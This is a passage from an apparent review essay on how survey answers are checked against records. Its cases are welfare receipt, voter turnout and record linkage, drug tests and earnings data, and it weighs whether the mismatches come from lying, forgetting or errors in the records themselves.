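The results are evidence that forgetting doesn't explain all the errors, but they fit the broader idea that people make honest mistakes. Patients who were hiding visits would leave out real ones far more often than they reported extra ones. Roughly equal numbers of omissions and additions look more like confusion on the part of the respondent or the clerk.

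Time helps distinguish between those two. If people simply forgot, surveys that asked about longer periods should miss more, but they don't always. Balamuth and colleagues found 36% underreporting for visits in the past two weeks, while Loewenstein found 11% for the past year. However, those studies differed in other ways, and within a single study people usually leave out more of the older events.

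Sudman and Bradburn proposed that omissions increase with time while telescoping errors decrease, so the two cancel out over a period of some length. Feather's data on hospital stays do not fit this model, because both overreporting and underreporting increased with the time since the stay. Fading memory would explain this, since people with vaguer memories of a stay could err in either direction. There is no obvious reason for clerical mistakes to increase with time since the stay.

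In 1981, Marquis and colleagues reviewed studies of sensitive subjects, including welfare, illegal drugs, arrests and mental illness. In studies that checked everyone, the net error for most of these subjects was again close to zero. This challenges the evidence that people hide shameful behaviour. Much of that evidence comes from studies of known drug users or known offenders. On welfare, at least, newer and much larger record checks have found a different result.

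### Food stamps and welfare

Celhay, Meyer and Mittag (2023), in *What leads to measurement errors*, linked three US government surveys to New York State's records of every household that received food stamps or cash welfare between 2007 and 2012. The surveys were the American Community Survey (ACS), the Current Population Survey (CPS) and the Survey of Income and Program Participation (SIPP), which follows the same households for several years. The ACS was the largest, and their sample from it contained more than 400,000 households. Because the records covered the whole state, the researchers could look both for recipients who didn't report benefits and for non-recipients who did.

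The share of recipients who failed to report a benefit was large in all three.

| Survey | Food stamps | Cash welfare |
|---|---|---|
| CPS | 37.3% | 59.0% |
| ACS | 24.9% | 58.7% |
| SIPP | 18.0% | 45.8% |

Overreporting was rare, at no more than 1.3% of households without the benefit. These households far outnumber recipients, so even a low rate produces many false reports, but still far too few to offset the omissions. For food stamps in the ACS, these rates imply about four omissions for every false report. Marquis's description of near-zero net error therefore does not apply here.

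Celhay and colleagues then found that households were more likely to leave out a benefit the longer ago they had last received it. In the CPS, each extra month since the last payment raised the chance of omission by 3.6 percentage points for both benefits, and in the ACS by 3.3 points for food stamps and 3.0 for welfare. The researchers held constant how many months of benefits the household had received, so the differences came mainly from when the interview happened to be, which makes them fairly convincing evidence of forgetting.

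Forgetting also explains much of the gap between the two surveys' omission rates. CPS interviews took place an average of 3.5 months after a household's last food stamp payment, compared with 1.6 months for ACS interviews. The researchers estimate that the longer delay in the CPS accounts for 57% of the gap.

They also found telescoping. ACS households that had received food stamps only before the period in question were 0.7 percentage points more likely than other nonrecipients to report receiving them during that period. That increase is large relative to the overall rate of 1.1%, but it produces few false reports.

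Salience, or how much the benefit matters to the household, had the expected effect. Each additional month of benefits made an omission one or two percentage points less likely in the CPS and ACS, and five points less likely for food stamps in the SIPP. Larger payments generally made little difference.

Celhay and colleagues measured stigma by the share of local households that received the benefit, on the theory that people are less ashamed of it where it is common. In the CPS, a recipient was 0.8 percentage points less likely to leave out food stamps for every ten-point rise in the local share. At that rate, local use would have to rise by about 47 points to offset one extra month of forgetting. The estimated effect was larger for cash welfare but close to zero for food stamps in the ACS, and the SIPP estimates were too imprecise to be useful.

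This comparison favours memory over shame, but perhaps by less than it appears to. A neighbourhood's share of recipients is a crude measure of how embarrassed any one person feels, and there are other signs of embarrassment. The stigma effect appeared only where an interviewer was present, and ACS recipients who answered in person were 16 points more likely to leave out food stamps than those who replied by mail, though the two groups weren't randomly assigned and may have differed in other ways. Recipients who refused many other questions were also more likely to leave out their benefits. In the CPS, the least cooperative recipients were 31 points more likely than cooperative ones to omit food stamps, which suggests that some people don't care to make the effort, rather than forgetting or feeling ashamed.

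Forgetting over time leaves most of the omissions unexplained. Multiplying the average delay in the CPS by the monthly effect gives about 13 points of the 37% omission rate. The welfare figure for the SIPP is even harder to explain by forgetting. These households had received about $560 a month, and the last payment had come little more than a month before the interview, yet almost half did not report it. Some may not have recognised the programme from the name in the question, which would be an honest mistake at the first of Tourangeau's steps, but others surely did recognise it.

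### Why honest errors might flatter

The main objection to the memory view is that honest mistakes should run in both directions, but almost all mistakes about voting are overreports. Tsai says this is why researchers seldom consider memory failure alone a primary cause of overreporting. Reports of food stamps and welfare raise the same problem because their errors are mostly omissions, although forgetting can explain that imbalance without dishonesty.

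Defenders of the memory view reply that people reconstruct the past partly from what they believe about themselves. Schoen (2011) describes how voters who can't recall which party they chose may infer it from the party they like now. Motivated reasoning may even change their long-term memory without their noticing. Henkel and Mather note that people can also confuse the sources of their memories. People who know that someone is a Republican are more likely to remember conservative-sounding remarks as coming from that person. Similarly, people who think of themselves as voters may be quick to believe that they voted.

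Cahalan, who reanalysed the Denver study in 1968, thought this kind of self-deception might have caused respondents' false claims of voting, because their accuracy had little to do with who interviewed them. A flattering self-image can also affect how people understand a question. In an example Tsai takes from Schaeffer, someone who sometimes drinks too much may think a question about excessive drinking is about alcoholism, and truthfully answer no.

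Stocké and Stark offer a way to combine the two views. As Tsai summarises their argument, most people answer honestly while they clearly remember the facts. As the memory fades, honesty constrains them less, and they say they voted because they wish they had. This would explain why errors are one-sided and why they increase with time, as Belli and colleagues (1999) and several other researchers have found.

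Yet fading memory cannot explain the 2008 election survey. Nearly all the interviews took place within two weeks of the election, but half the people recorded as not voting said they had voted. People could mistake a habit of voting or a plan to vote for having voted, even on the first day. But this confusion would have to be remarkably common to mislead so many people about whether they had voted that month.

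The reply also makes the memory view harder to test, because if people's memories are themselves biased toward flattering answers, the two views disagree only about whether people know their answers are false. An ANES experiment from 2000 came close to testing this. Interviewers asked people from the 1998 survey what they would say about voting that year if they wanted to make the best possible impression. In this group, 81% said they would claim to have voted, compared with the 60% who had claimed it in 1998. In another group, asked about making the worst impression, 28% said they would claim to have voted, compared with 67% who had claimed it in 1998. Most people evidently know which answer looks better, but the experiment could not show whether they had that in mind when they first answered.

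## The view that the wrong record was compared

A truthful answer can also produce a mismatch. To check whether someone voted, American researchers have to find that person in a list of registered voters, usually by name, address and date of birth. If they can't find someone who did vote, they normally count that person as a nonvoter, so an honest "yes" looks false.

Matthew Berent, Jon Krosnick and Arthur Lupia argue that this happens often enough to make respondents look much less honest than they are. They set out the evidence in a 2011 working paper, *The Quality of Government Records and Over-estimation of Registration and Turnout*, and extended the argument in *Measuring Voter Registration and Turnout in Surveys* (2016). In their view, surveys may overstate turnout largely because voters are more willing than nonvoters to take part.

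### Searching for 994 people in six states

The ANES compared respondents' answers about voting with local records in the 1970s and 1980s and then stopped. According to Berent and colleagues, its directors had decided that the records were no more valid than the answers. Ansolabehere and Hersh say the checks cost too much.

Krosnick and Lupia, who directed the ANES from 2005 to 2009, wanted to revive the checks using electronic records. They tried to contact 22 companies that sell voter data, but most wouldn't explain in detail how they matched respondents to records. So the team obtained the voter files of six large states, with about 65 million entries, and searched them for 994 members of an online panel.

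They tried three rules. The strict rule accepted a record only if the names, address and birth date were all identical to the respondent's. The moderate rule allowed small differences in names and addresses, such as "Chris" for "Christopher". The loose rule also allowed a small difference in the birth date, or a completely different address if the birth date was identical.

| | Registered | Voted in 2008 |
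|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | 45.6% | 39.6% |
| Moderate rule | 65.4% | 56.3% |
| Loose rule | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| Respondents' own answers | 85.0% | 78.5% |
| Official figures | 87.8% | 63.0% |

(The official figures are estimates for adult citizens in homes with a landline telephone, the population from which the panel came.)

People's own answers about registration came within three points of the official figure, while even the loose rule fell ten points short. For turnout, the loose rule came closest, which researchers would usually count as a success. But a rule that misses registered people will also miss some voters, so, false matches aside, more than 65.9% of the respondents must have voted. In *Measuring Voter Registration and Turnout in Surveys*, Berent and colleagues call accuracy of this kind "likely an illusion" and conclude that two errors cancelled out. The respondents voted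 at a higher rate than the public, and the search then missed some of their votes.

Under every rule, about 93% of the people they had found gave an answer about voting that agreed with their record. Between 88% and 90% of the people found had voted, compared with 72% of all registered people in the six states. This supports the idea that people who answer surveys are unusually likely to vote.

Results also varied from state to state. In North Carolina, the researchers found only 58% of respondents using the loose rule, though the official registration rate was 93%. Respondents there were more likely to withhold their birth date or to give a post office box as their address, and the state's file listed ages instead of birth dates. Requiring more identifying details to match could make the results worse. When the researchers added telephone numbers to the strict rule, they found 10 of the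 129 Pennsylvanians who said they were registered.

The official registration figure is less reliable than it looks because voter lists include people who have died or moved away. Berent and colleagues lowered it to 84.3% to allow for this, but the true figure may be lower still. In 2016, according to Enamorado and Imai, the national voter file implied that 80.4% of eligible Americans were registered, or 76.6% without those whom states had marked as inactive. In a large government survey, only 70.3% said they were registered. If the 2008 lists were similarly inflated, some of the 85% who said they were registered were not, and the close match between their answers and the official figure was also partly due to two errors cancelling out.

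### How probabilistic linkage works

Under a fixed rule, a record with the right name and birth date but an old address either passes or fails. In 1969, Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published a statistical alternative that weighs the evidence from all the fields together. An Australian government guide, *Probabilistic Linking*, says this method is generally used when people have no unique identifier, such as an identity number, or an unreliable one.

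Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, part of the documentation for a free linkage program, lists three quantities that the method needs:

- *m*, the chance that a field such as surname agrees when two records belong to the same person. It is below 1 because people marry, move house and make typing errors.
- *u*, the chance that the field agrees when the records belong to different people.
- λ, the chance that two records picked at random belong to the same person.

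Agreement on a field adds log₂(*m*/*u*) to the score for that pair of records. Disagreement adds log₂[(1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*)], which is normally negative. A shared address therefore adds far more to the score than a shared sex, because two strangers often have the same sex but almost never the same address.

The total has to overcome the odds against any particular record being the right one. In a file of 180 million people that contains the respondent once, those odds are 180 million to one. Log₂ of 180 million is about 27.4, so a total of 27.4 makes a match as likely as not, and each additional point doubles the odds in its favour.

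Suppose a researcher is looking for a woman in such a file and has her name, year of birth and address. The numbers here are invented.

| Field | *m* | *u* | If it agrees | If it differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First name | 0.95 | 1 in 200 | +7.6 | −4.3 |
| Surname | 0.95 | 1 in 2,000 | +10.9 | −4.3 |
| Year of birth | 0.95 | 1 in 60 | +5.8 | −4.3 |
| Address | 0.90 | 1 in 10 million | +23.1 | −3.3 |

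If all four fields agree, the total is 47.4, and the odds are about a million to one that the record is hers. If she moved after the election and gave the survey her new address, but the voter file still has the old one, her total drops to 21.0, and the odds are about 88 to one against a match. A researcher who accepts only probable matches will reject her record and miss her vote.

The caution is reasonable, since about seven strangers in a file of this size would share her first name, surname and year of birth. The remedy is better information, such as her exact date of birth, which perhaps one stranger in 21,900 shares. Including it raises the total to 29.5 and the probability of a match to about 81%. With her old address, the odds would return to a million to one.

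Real record checks do seem less reliable for people who have moved. The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, looked at people who said they had voted in the 2014 congressional elections. Of those with a record of voting, 70% had lived at the same address for five years or more, compared with 48% of those without one. However, people who have recently moved are also less likely to vote, so the difference could reflect false claims as well as missed matches. Pew decided to rely on the records anyway, because it judged overreporting to be the larger error.

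### Linkage in the 2016 surveys

Enamorado and Imai used fastLink, an open-source program that applies the Fellegi–Sunter method to very large files. It estimates *m*, *u* and λ from the patterns of agreement in the data, so users don't have to supply them. It can also count names that are similar but not identical as partial matches.

Comparing each of the 4,271 ANES respondents with everyone in the national file would have taken more than 750 billion comparisons, so the researchers compared respondents only with people of the same sex in the same state. If a respondent's best candidate had a match probability below 0.75, they searched the other states for people with nearly identical names and the same age. This second search found 51 of the 1,100 remaining ANES respondents and 874 of the 23,585 from the CCES. Researchers can't tell which of the others were unregistered and which had records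 that the search missed.

The basic method assumes that fields agree or differ independently, but relatives often share both a surname and an address. Human reviewers can catch some of the resulting errors. Those who checked the ANES matches rejected 284, including 124 in which the software had paired the respondent with someone of the same name and household but a clearly different age or birthday. Many of these pairs were probably a parent and child.

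Review had different effects on the two surveys:

| | Software alone | After human review | Official turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANES | 65.0% | 59.8% | 58.8% |
| CCES | 55.7% | 50.3% | 58.8% |

The ANES drew its sample from a list of addresses, so it had a complete address for every respondent. About 14% of CCES respondents gave no address or only a post office box. Enamorado and Imai think that reviewers of the CCES matches rejected many correct ones because the address was missing or wrong, which made more voters look like nonvoters.

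They treat closeness to official turnout as a sign of success, the reasoning Berent and colleagues warned against. Jackman and Spahn (2018), in *Why Does the American National Election Study Overestimate Voter Turnout?*, found that turnout among people who answered the 2012 face-to-face survey was about seven points higher than among the public. If the same was true in 2016, accurate matching should have put turnout in the ANES at about 66%. The software's figure before review was closer to 66% than the figure after review.

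fastLink is open source, so other researchers can inspect its method, which they can't do with a company's secret one. Enamorado and Imai found that fastLink performed at least as well as the commercial matching of the same CCES respondents.

### How missed matches make honest people look dishonest

Suppose 100 people truthfully answer a survey about whether they voted, and 70 of them did. The researchers fail to find records for 10% of the voters, or seven people, so they count 37 people as nonvoters, the 30 who didn't vote and the seven whose records they missed. Those seven said they had voted, so 19% of the apparent nonvoters wrongly appear to have lied.

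More generally, if a share *v* of respondents voted and researchers miss a share *f* of the voters' records, the share of apparent nonvoters who seem to have lied is

*vf* / (1 − *v* + *vf*).

If turnout is 70%, researchers would have to miss 43% of voters' records for missed records alone to make half of the apparent nonvoters look as if they had lied about voting. Few people would expect a competent search to miss that many.

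The more respondents really voted, the smaller the share of voters Catalist would have to miss to explain the unmatched reports. In the 2008 CCES, 84.3% of respondents said they had voted, including 16.4% who had no record of voting. If they were all telling the truth, Catalist must have missed 16.4 out of every 84.3 voters, or about a fifth. That is possible. Judging by the official registration figures, the moderate rule in the six-state trial missed more than a fifth of registered people. The dispute over the 2008 results therefore depends on how well Catalist found respondents' voting records.

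### The case for commercial matching

Ansolabehere and Hersh reply that Berent and colleagues had trouble finding people because they searched raw government files, while companies like Catalist put most of their effort into improving the files before anyone searches them.

One improvement is to keep old records. Berent and colleagues used copies of the voter files from 2010, by which time officials had removed some people who voted in 2008. Catalist collects each file several times a year and keeps the voting history of people who disappear from it. About 3% of the CCES respondents it matched had since been dropped from the official lists.

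Catalist also uses the Post Office's change-of-address register to trace people who have moved, though not everyone who moves tells the Post Office. It merges duplicate entries and buys missing birth dates from marketing companies. It used a bought exact birth date for 17% of the matched respondents. In the invented example above, an exact birth date or an old address was enough to find the woman who had moved.

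Catalist first gathers every record that could plausibly belong to the respondent, for instance by including people born a few years before or after the year the respondent gave. It then selects the best match and calculates how confident it is in that match. Catalist keeps the exact formula secret, so Ansolabehere and Hersh tested the results.

They already had a random sample of voter records from Florida. They gave Catalist part of the information in each record, and Catalist sent back what its own database said about the person. The researchers then compared details that they had withheld:

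| Detail withheld from Catalist | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Race | 99.9% |
| Exact date of registration | 92.4% |
| Voted in 2006, according to the state's file | 94% |
| Did not vote in 2006, according to the state's file | 96% |

This is good evidence that Catalist rarely matches people to strangers. Race is less useful for detecting confusion between relatives, who usually share it, but registration dates can help because a father and son would seldom have registered on the same day. Ansolabehere and Hersh think most of the disagreements on registration dates and votes arose because officials had changed the records in the meantime.

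The test is less informative about missed matches, which worry Berent and colleagues. Everyone in the sample was in the voter file, and the identifying details came from that file. Survey respondents give nicknames, mistype their street or have moved since they registered, so they should be harder to find. Catalist also told the researchers that when it is unsure, it prefers not to make a match, because political campaigns don't want to mistake one voter for another.

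Ansolabehere and Hersh offered to have Catalist match the 2008 ANES respondents, which would have allowed a more direct comparison, but the offer was declined.

### People whose records were found

The best way to avoid the problem of missed matches is to set aside everyone who couldn't be found in the records. Berent and colleagues did so, and took the 93% agreement among the rest as evidence that people answer honestly. Enamorado and Imai object that this figure combines voters and nonvoters. Most of the people who were found had voted, and voters almost always say so. A high overall rate of agreement is therefore weak evidence of how nonvoters answer.

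The working paper's own figures support the objection. Under the loose rule, about 88% of the people found had a record of voting and about 12% did not. Answers and records disagreed for 7.5% of the people found, all of whom said they had voted but had no record of it. So more than half of the recorded nonvoters said they had voted. They number only about a hundred people, and officials may have failed to record some of their votes, but the result doesn't suggest that nonvoters are unusually honest.

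In the much larger 2016 surveys, 31% to 44% of registered nonvoters also claimed to have voted. But these people once took the trouble to register, so they may be more likely than unregistered people to think of themselves as voters. The rate at which they claim to have voted may not hold for everyone who has no record.

### Choosing which mistake to risk

A looser search finds more of the right records but also more of the wrong ones. Whether a false match is worse than a missed one depends on the purpose. A campaign wants to avoid false matches, while intelligence agencies, according to Ansolabehere and Hersh, would rather look at too many people than overlook a threat.

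Missed matches and false matches affect a study of honesty differently. If researchers count everyone they can't find as a nonvoter, each voter they miss adds an apparent false claim. A false match, which links a person to a stranger's record, can make an honest voter look like a liar if the stranger didn't vote. If the stranger did vote, it can hide a nonvoter's false claim or make an honest nonvoter seem to have denied voting. The very low rate of apparent denials in most studies therefore suggests that false matches are uncommon, but it doesn't show that missed matches are.

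The choice of rule can also affect conclusions about who votes. Berent and colleagues used the same personal characteristics to predict turnout under each rule. Education was a significant predictor when they measured turnout with people's own answers or the loose rule, but not with either of the stricter rules. A finding based on only one rule may therefore be a result of that rule.

### Consent and fraudulent respondents

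Researchers can search only for people who identify themselves. In the 2016 CCES, besides the missing addresses, nearly 3% of respondents left out their first or last name and another 5% gave only initials. When a survey asks for permission, it can lose far more people. In November 2024, Pew Research Center surveyed 11,114 people online who had volunteered through advertisements, email lists and similar sources, and asked whether they would give their name and address so that it could look them up in a voter file. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* reports that 49% agreed and Pew found 73% of those, leaving 36% of the original sample.

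Pew was testing whether the search would screen out fraudulent respondents, who rush through surveys to collect the rewards. One sign of fraud is answering "yes" to everything, so Pew counted how many people said yes to at least 10 of 15 questions, many about uncommon characteristics.

| Group | Said yes at least ten times |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 7% |
| Declined to give name and address | 3% |
| Agreed to give name and address | 12% |
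| Matched to a voter record | 12% |

The people who refused to identify themselves gave better answers than those who agreed. This is evidence against NORC's suspicion that cooperative people answer more carefully than most. Those who refused may simply have been cautious about privacy, while people who tend to say yes to any question will also agree to give their address.

Some fraudulent respondents had a match in the voter file, and Pew points out that the details they gave may not have been their own. No matching method can detect this. If a man enters his neighbour's name, address and age, every field matches, and the researcher compares the man's answers with the neighbour's voting record.

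Trap questions worked much better. For example, Pew asked whether people had visited the International Space Station, and 10% said they had. Removing everyone who failed any of four such questions reduced the share who answered "yes" ten or more times to 1%. Researchers may therefore need to check whether respondents in an online volunteer sample are genuine before using records to test their honesty.

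### Denmark

Danish researchers can tell which record belongs to whom because every Dane has a unique civil registration number. The state uses the same register to draw up its voter lists, which automatically include every eligible citizen. In *Bias in Self-reported Voting and How it Distorts Turnout Models*, Dahlgaard, Hansen and colleagues (2019) linked a survey on the 2015 election to turnout records from 72 of the country's 98 municipalities. They had records for both the people who answered and those who refused to take part.

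| | Turnout |
|---|---|
| All voters under 76, from records | 86.4% |
| People who did not answer the survey, from records | 77.9% |
| People who answered the survey, from records | 93.3% |
| People who answered the survey, from their own answers | 96.2% |

These results partly support both sides of the American dispute. The survey overstated turnout by nearly ten points, about seven of them because voters were more likely than nonvoters to take part, as Berent and colleagues would expect. But some nonvoters also made false claims. Nearly 7% of the people who answered had not voted, but fewer than 4% said so, which means at least two fifths of the nonvoters did not admit it. That rate is similar to those in the American surveys. The estimate rests on only about a hundred nonvoters, and polling staff can mark the wrong name on a paper list, but failed searches can't explain the discrepancy.

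Overreporting is real, and better matching won't eliminate it, but its size in the United States is less certain. In the 2016 surveys, between 23% and 36% of respondents had no match in the voter file, depending on the survey and on whether people reviewed the matches. Researchers usually count all of these respondents as nonvoters. Most probably were, since many Americans aren't registered, but any voters among them make overreporting look more common than it is.

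## How errors in the record change the verdict: drug tests and payroll data

The Danish researchers could be nearly certain that they had found the right person's record, but even the right person's record can contain errors. A urine test can miss a drug, and an employer can report the wrong pay. Researchers studying drug use and earnings have revised their view of how honest people were after learning more about the records.

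### How weak drug tests made people look honest

Until the mid-1980s, most researchers thought people described their drug use fairly accurately. In *The Validity of Self-Reported Drug Use in Survey Research*, Harrison cites a 1990 review in which earlier studies generally put the validity of answers at 70% or higher, and some at 90% or higher.

Wish, Hoffman and Nemes explain in *The Validity of Self-Reports of Drug Use at Treatment Admission* why such figures were probably too high. Many of the studies had no independent evidence of drug use. They checked only whether a person's answers were consistent, for example whether people who reported more drug use also reported more crime, so someone who hid both would pass. Other studies tested urine, but with thin-layer chromatography, which relied on subjective judgement. In a US Justice Department comparison, this method missed 52% to 92% of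 the samples that contained a drug.

Suppose 100 of 200 people have recently used a drug. Forty of the users admit it and 60 deny it, while the 100 non-users truthfully say no.

| | Perfect test | Test that misses 70% of users |
|---|---|---|
| Users who deny it and test positive | 60 | 18 |
| Users who admit it and test positive | 40 | 12 |
| Denials that the test seems to confirm | 100 of 160 | 142 of 160 |
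| Answers that agree with the test | 140 of 200 | 154 of 200 |
| Share of people testing positive who admit use | 40% | 40% |

With the weak test, 89% of denials look true instead of 63%, even though people's answers are the same. The bottom row doesn't change because this test misses candid and secretive users equally often. Later researchers mostly relied on that measure, but it can also mislead, because an insensitive test detects mainly heavy users, who may be more willing than others to admit their drug use.

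### Arrestees and former patients

In the 1980s laboratories adopted immunoassays, which use antibodies to detect drugs. In the Justice Department's comparison, two of these tests missed between 2% and 41% of positive samples, with the worst results for marijuana. The first large study to cast doubt on what people said about their drug use was Drug Use Forecasting, which used one of these tests and began in several American cities in 1987. Interviewers approached people in jail soon after their arrest, promised them confidentiality, asked about drug use in the past few days and then requested a urine sample. These are the results for 1991, as Harrison gives them:

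| | Reported use in past three days | Tested positive |
|---|---|---|
| Marijuana | 17.7% | 17.4% |
| Cocaine | 21.1% | 41.3% |
| Opiates | 4.9% | 7.1% |

The share of arrestees who reported using marijuana was almost identical to the share who tested positive, but these were often different people. Only 9.3% of arrestees both reported marijuana use and tested positive for it. About 8% tested positive after denying use, and about 8% reported use but tested negative. For cocaine, the answer and the test agreed for 77.2% of arrestees, which implies that just under half of those who tested positive had admitted using it. The arrestees were waiting to appear before a judge, and Harrison finds it more surprising that so many told the truth than that others didn't.

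Patients in drug treatment seem to have less to hide. Wish and colleagues studied people entering treatment in Washington, DC, 106 of whom gave both urine and hair samples. Of those whose hair tested positive for opiates, 96% had reported using heroin in the past month. For cocaine, the figure was 75%. Many of these people probably wanted methadone, a treatment for heroin addiction, so admitting heroin use was in their interest.

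The researchers also interviewed 39 people at least three months after they had left treatment. Only 46% of those who tested positive for opiates, and 52% of those who tested positive for cocaine, reported using the drug in the past 90 days. This group was small and differed somewhat from the first in age and past heroin use. In this group, about three quarters of the people with the most drug in their hair admitted using it, compared with a third or fewer of the rest. This supports the suspicion that a test which finds only heavy users will make users seem more candid than they are.

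An experiment that Wish and colleagues describe gives better evidence of deliberate concealment. Researchers randomly gave some people on a waiting list for treatment low doses of methadone and some support, while others went on waiting. At the start, people in both groups who tested positive were about equally likely to admit it. About four months later they were not:

| Tested positive and reported use in past 48 hours | Still waiting | Given methadone |
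|---|---|---|
| Opiates | 80% | 56% |
| Cocaine | 63% | 33% |

Few people would forget what they had taken in the past two days, and the groups took the same tests. The researchers suggested that people who had received methadone wanted to show that it had helped. Some of them may instead have answered truthfully, because they had stopped using the drug a few days earlier but still had traces of it in their urine. Either way, an evaluation that relied on people's answers would have made the treatment look more effective than it was.

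Harrison and Hughes, in *Introduction—The Validity of Self-Reported Drug Use*, write that in the newer studies of arrestees and former patients, people reported about half or less of their recent drug use. They also describe a study of steel plant workers in which more people reported recent use than tested positive. In that study, 9.4% of workers reported use and 7.8% tested positive in urine. Among those who gave hair, 9.9% reported use and 6.2% tested positive. Yet only about half of the workers who tested positive had reported using drugs. Some users must have denied their use, while a larger number admitted use that the tests did not detect.

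### Young people in the general population

Arrestees and patients are unusual people in unusual circumstances, so their answers don't show how honest most people are. *Comparing Drug Testing and Self-Report of Drug Use* (Harrison, Martin and colleagues, 2007) reports a study of the general population. In 2000 and 2001, interviewers visited 4,465 Americans aged 12 to 25 at home. Respondents heard the drug questions through headphones and entered their answers on a laptop, so that the answers stayed private. At the end, the interviewer offered $25 each for a urine sample and a hair sample, and 89% of respondents gave at least one.

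The study asked about several periods, and the urine results depended heavily on which one the researchers used.

| Drug and period | Denied use but tested positive | Reported use but tested negative |
|---|---|---|
| Any tobacco, past 30 days | 5.8% | 9.6% |
| Cigarettes or cigars, past 7 days | 8.6% | 5.4% |
| Cigarettes or cigars, past 3 days | 7.7% | 3.6% |
| Marijuana, past 30 days | 4.4% | 5.8% |
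| Marijuana, past 7 days | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| Marijuana, past 3 days | 5.2% | 1.7% |
| Cocaine, past 30 days | 1.1% | 0.6% |

(These are percentages of everyone tested. Too few people used opiates or stimulants for the study to draw conclusions about them.)

For cocaine, answers and tests agreed for about 98% of people, but nearly all of these were non-users. Only 1.4% tested positive, and about four fifths of them had denied using cocaine in the past month. Among people who tested positive for marijuana, 39% had denied using it, and for tobacco 20% had. Social-desirability bias would predict this order, with the most denial for the most disreputable drug, but the cocaine figure is based on roughly 50 people.

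That explanation fits the tobacco errors less well. Over 30 days, more people reported using tobacco but tested negative than denied using it but tested positive. The limits of the test explain much of this difference, though teenagers might also boast about smoking.

### Why a negative test doesn't refute an admission

A urine test can detect a drug only for a limited time, called the detection window. According to Harrison and colleagues, cocaine and opiates usually remain detectable for one to three days and amphetamines for two to four. Marijuana can remain detectable for up to 30 days in heavy users, but for a much shorter time after a single use. Someone who smoked it once three weeks ago would be correct to report using it in the past month, but would probably test negative.

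This is why the results in the table depend so much on the period the question covers. When the question about marijuana covered three days instead of 30, the share of people who reported use but tested negative fell from 5.8% to 1.7%, while the share who denied use but tested positive rose from 4.4% to 5.2%. A heavy user who stopped last week can truthfully deny using marijuana in the past three days and still test positive.

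Traces from earlier use can also make cocaine users look less honest than they are. Harrison and Hughes describe a trial in which 37 methadone patients filled in a questionnaire and gave urine three times a week. They reported cocaine use on 20% of occasions and tested positive on 68%. The amounts in their urine suggested that part of this gap came from cocaine taken before the period they were asked about. The waiting-list experiment fits this explanation. At the start, 53% to 62% of those who tested positive for cocaine reported using it in the past 48 hours, but more than 80% reported use in the past 30 days.

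Hair tests cover a longer period than urine tests. Wish and colleagues tested samples of up to 3.9 centimetres, or about three months' growth. But new hair takes about a week to emerge from the scalp, so the sample does not cover the most recent days. A person who used cocaine for the first time yesterday could test positive in urine and negative in hair, and both results would be correct.

A test also needs a threshold, the concentration above which the laboratory calls a sample positive. To detect smoking, the 2007 study measured cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine, and set the threshold at 100 nanograms per millilitre. People who said they smoked no more than one cigarette a day had a median level of 30, so most of them tested negative. Of the people who reported using tobacco in the past month but tested negative, 43% said they had used it in the past three days. Harrison and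 colleagues take this as a sign that the threshold was too high.

Lowering the threshold would create a different error, because non-smokers who spend a lot of time around smoke also average about 30 nanograms. No threshold can separate them from light smokers. Very high levels are more informative. In a German study of young people with diabetes, 46 had more than 500 nanograms, which the researchers took to indicate regular smoking. Twelve of the 46 said they didn't smoke, and the choice of threshold is unlikely to explain those denials.

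Hair can also be contaminated. Researchers have found cocaine in children's hair, presumably from dust or smoke, and they disagree about whether washing a sample removes such contamination. Some studies find that coarse, dark hair retains more of a drug than other hair, which could make some ethnic groups look less honest than others. Bleaching, dyeing and perming remove some of the drug.

The hair tests in the 2007 study had such serious problems that the researchers didn't compare them with people's answers. More than half of the samples were too small to test. The laboratory's thresholds for marijuana were also far too high. Even after a reduction, the threshold for confirming a result in the second year was 20 times the industry standard. In the first year, no hair sample tested positive for marijuana, although more than one in ten respondents reported using it in the past month. A researcher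 who assumed the tests were correct would have concluded that all of these respondents had falsely reported using marijuana.

### Earnings and tax records

Payroll records seem more reliable than drug tests, since employers keep track of what they pay. Economists long assumed that the records were correct and treated any difference between them and a respondent's answer as the respondent's error. *The Extent of Measurement Error in Longitudinal Earnings Data* (Bound and Krueger 1989; journal version 1991) is the best-known comparison of survey answers with payroll data. It compared Americans' answers about their 1976 and 1977 annual earnings in the Current Population Survey with the earnings that employers had reported to the Social Security Administration. The main sample contained 2,924 men and 465 women, all heads of households.

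Among people whose full earnings appeared in the tax records, 12% of men and 14% of women reported their earnings correctly to the dollar, and more than 40% came within 2.5%. The average error was close to zero, but among men, high earners tended to understate their pay and low earners to overstate it. Economists call this mean reversion because it pulls the answers towards the average. Bound and Krueger estimated that in 1977, a man who earned 10% more than another reported earning only about 8% more. Women's answers showed almost no mean reversion.

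Inequality research based on men's answers would therefore understate the gap between rich and poor. *Measurement Error in Earnings Data in the Health and Retirement Study*, which compares older American workers' answers with their employers' tax forms, also found that errors became more negative as recorded earnings rose. In Austria, *Differences Between Household Income from Surveys and Registers* found that higher-income groups tended to report less than the registers showed, and lower-income groups more.

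Errors in the record would produce this pattern even if everyone answered perfectly. If an employer's form overstates a woman's pay, she appears in the data as a higher earner who understates her income. If the form leaves out some of her pay, she appears as a lower earner who exaggerates. The pattern may also have human causes. Rich people may be discreet and poor people embarrassed, or both may give a typical figure when they can't recall the exact one.

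Bound and Krueger knew this and gave several reasons to trust the records. They accepted a match only when a person's social security number, name, age, sex and race all agreed. The results hardly changed when they limited the sample to men with a single employer, whose tax records should be the most complete. They also argued that if bad records had caused the pattern, it should have appeared among women too, since women's records had no obvious reason to be better.

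These arguments are reasonable, but the evidence had a large gap. The tax records showed earnings only up to the maximum subject to social security tax, which was $16,500 in 1977, and nearly half of the men earned more. The researchers had to infer these men's true earnings with a statistical model. The pattern also appeared, though more weakly, among men below the limit.

### How a few false matches imitate misreporting

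Kapteyn and Ypma (2007), in *Measurement Error and Misclassification*, dropped the assumption that the record is the truth. Using a small Swedish sample of people aged 50 and over, they allowed that some people might have been matched to a stranger's record. Most of the mean reversion then disappeared.

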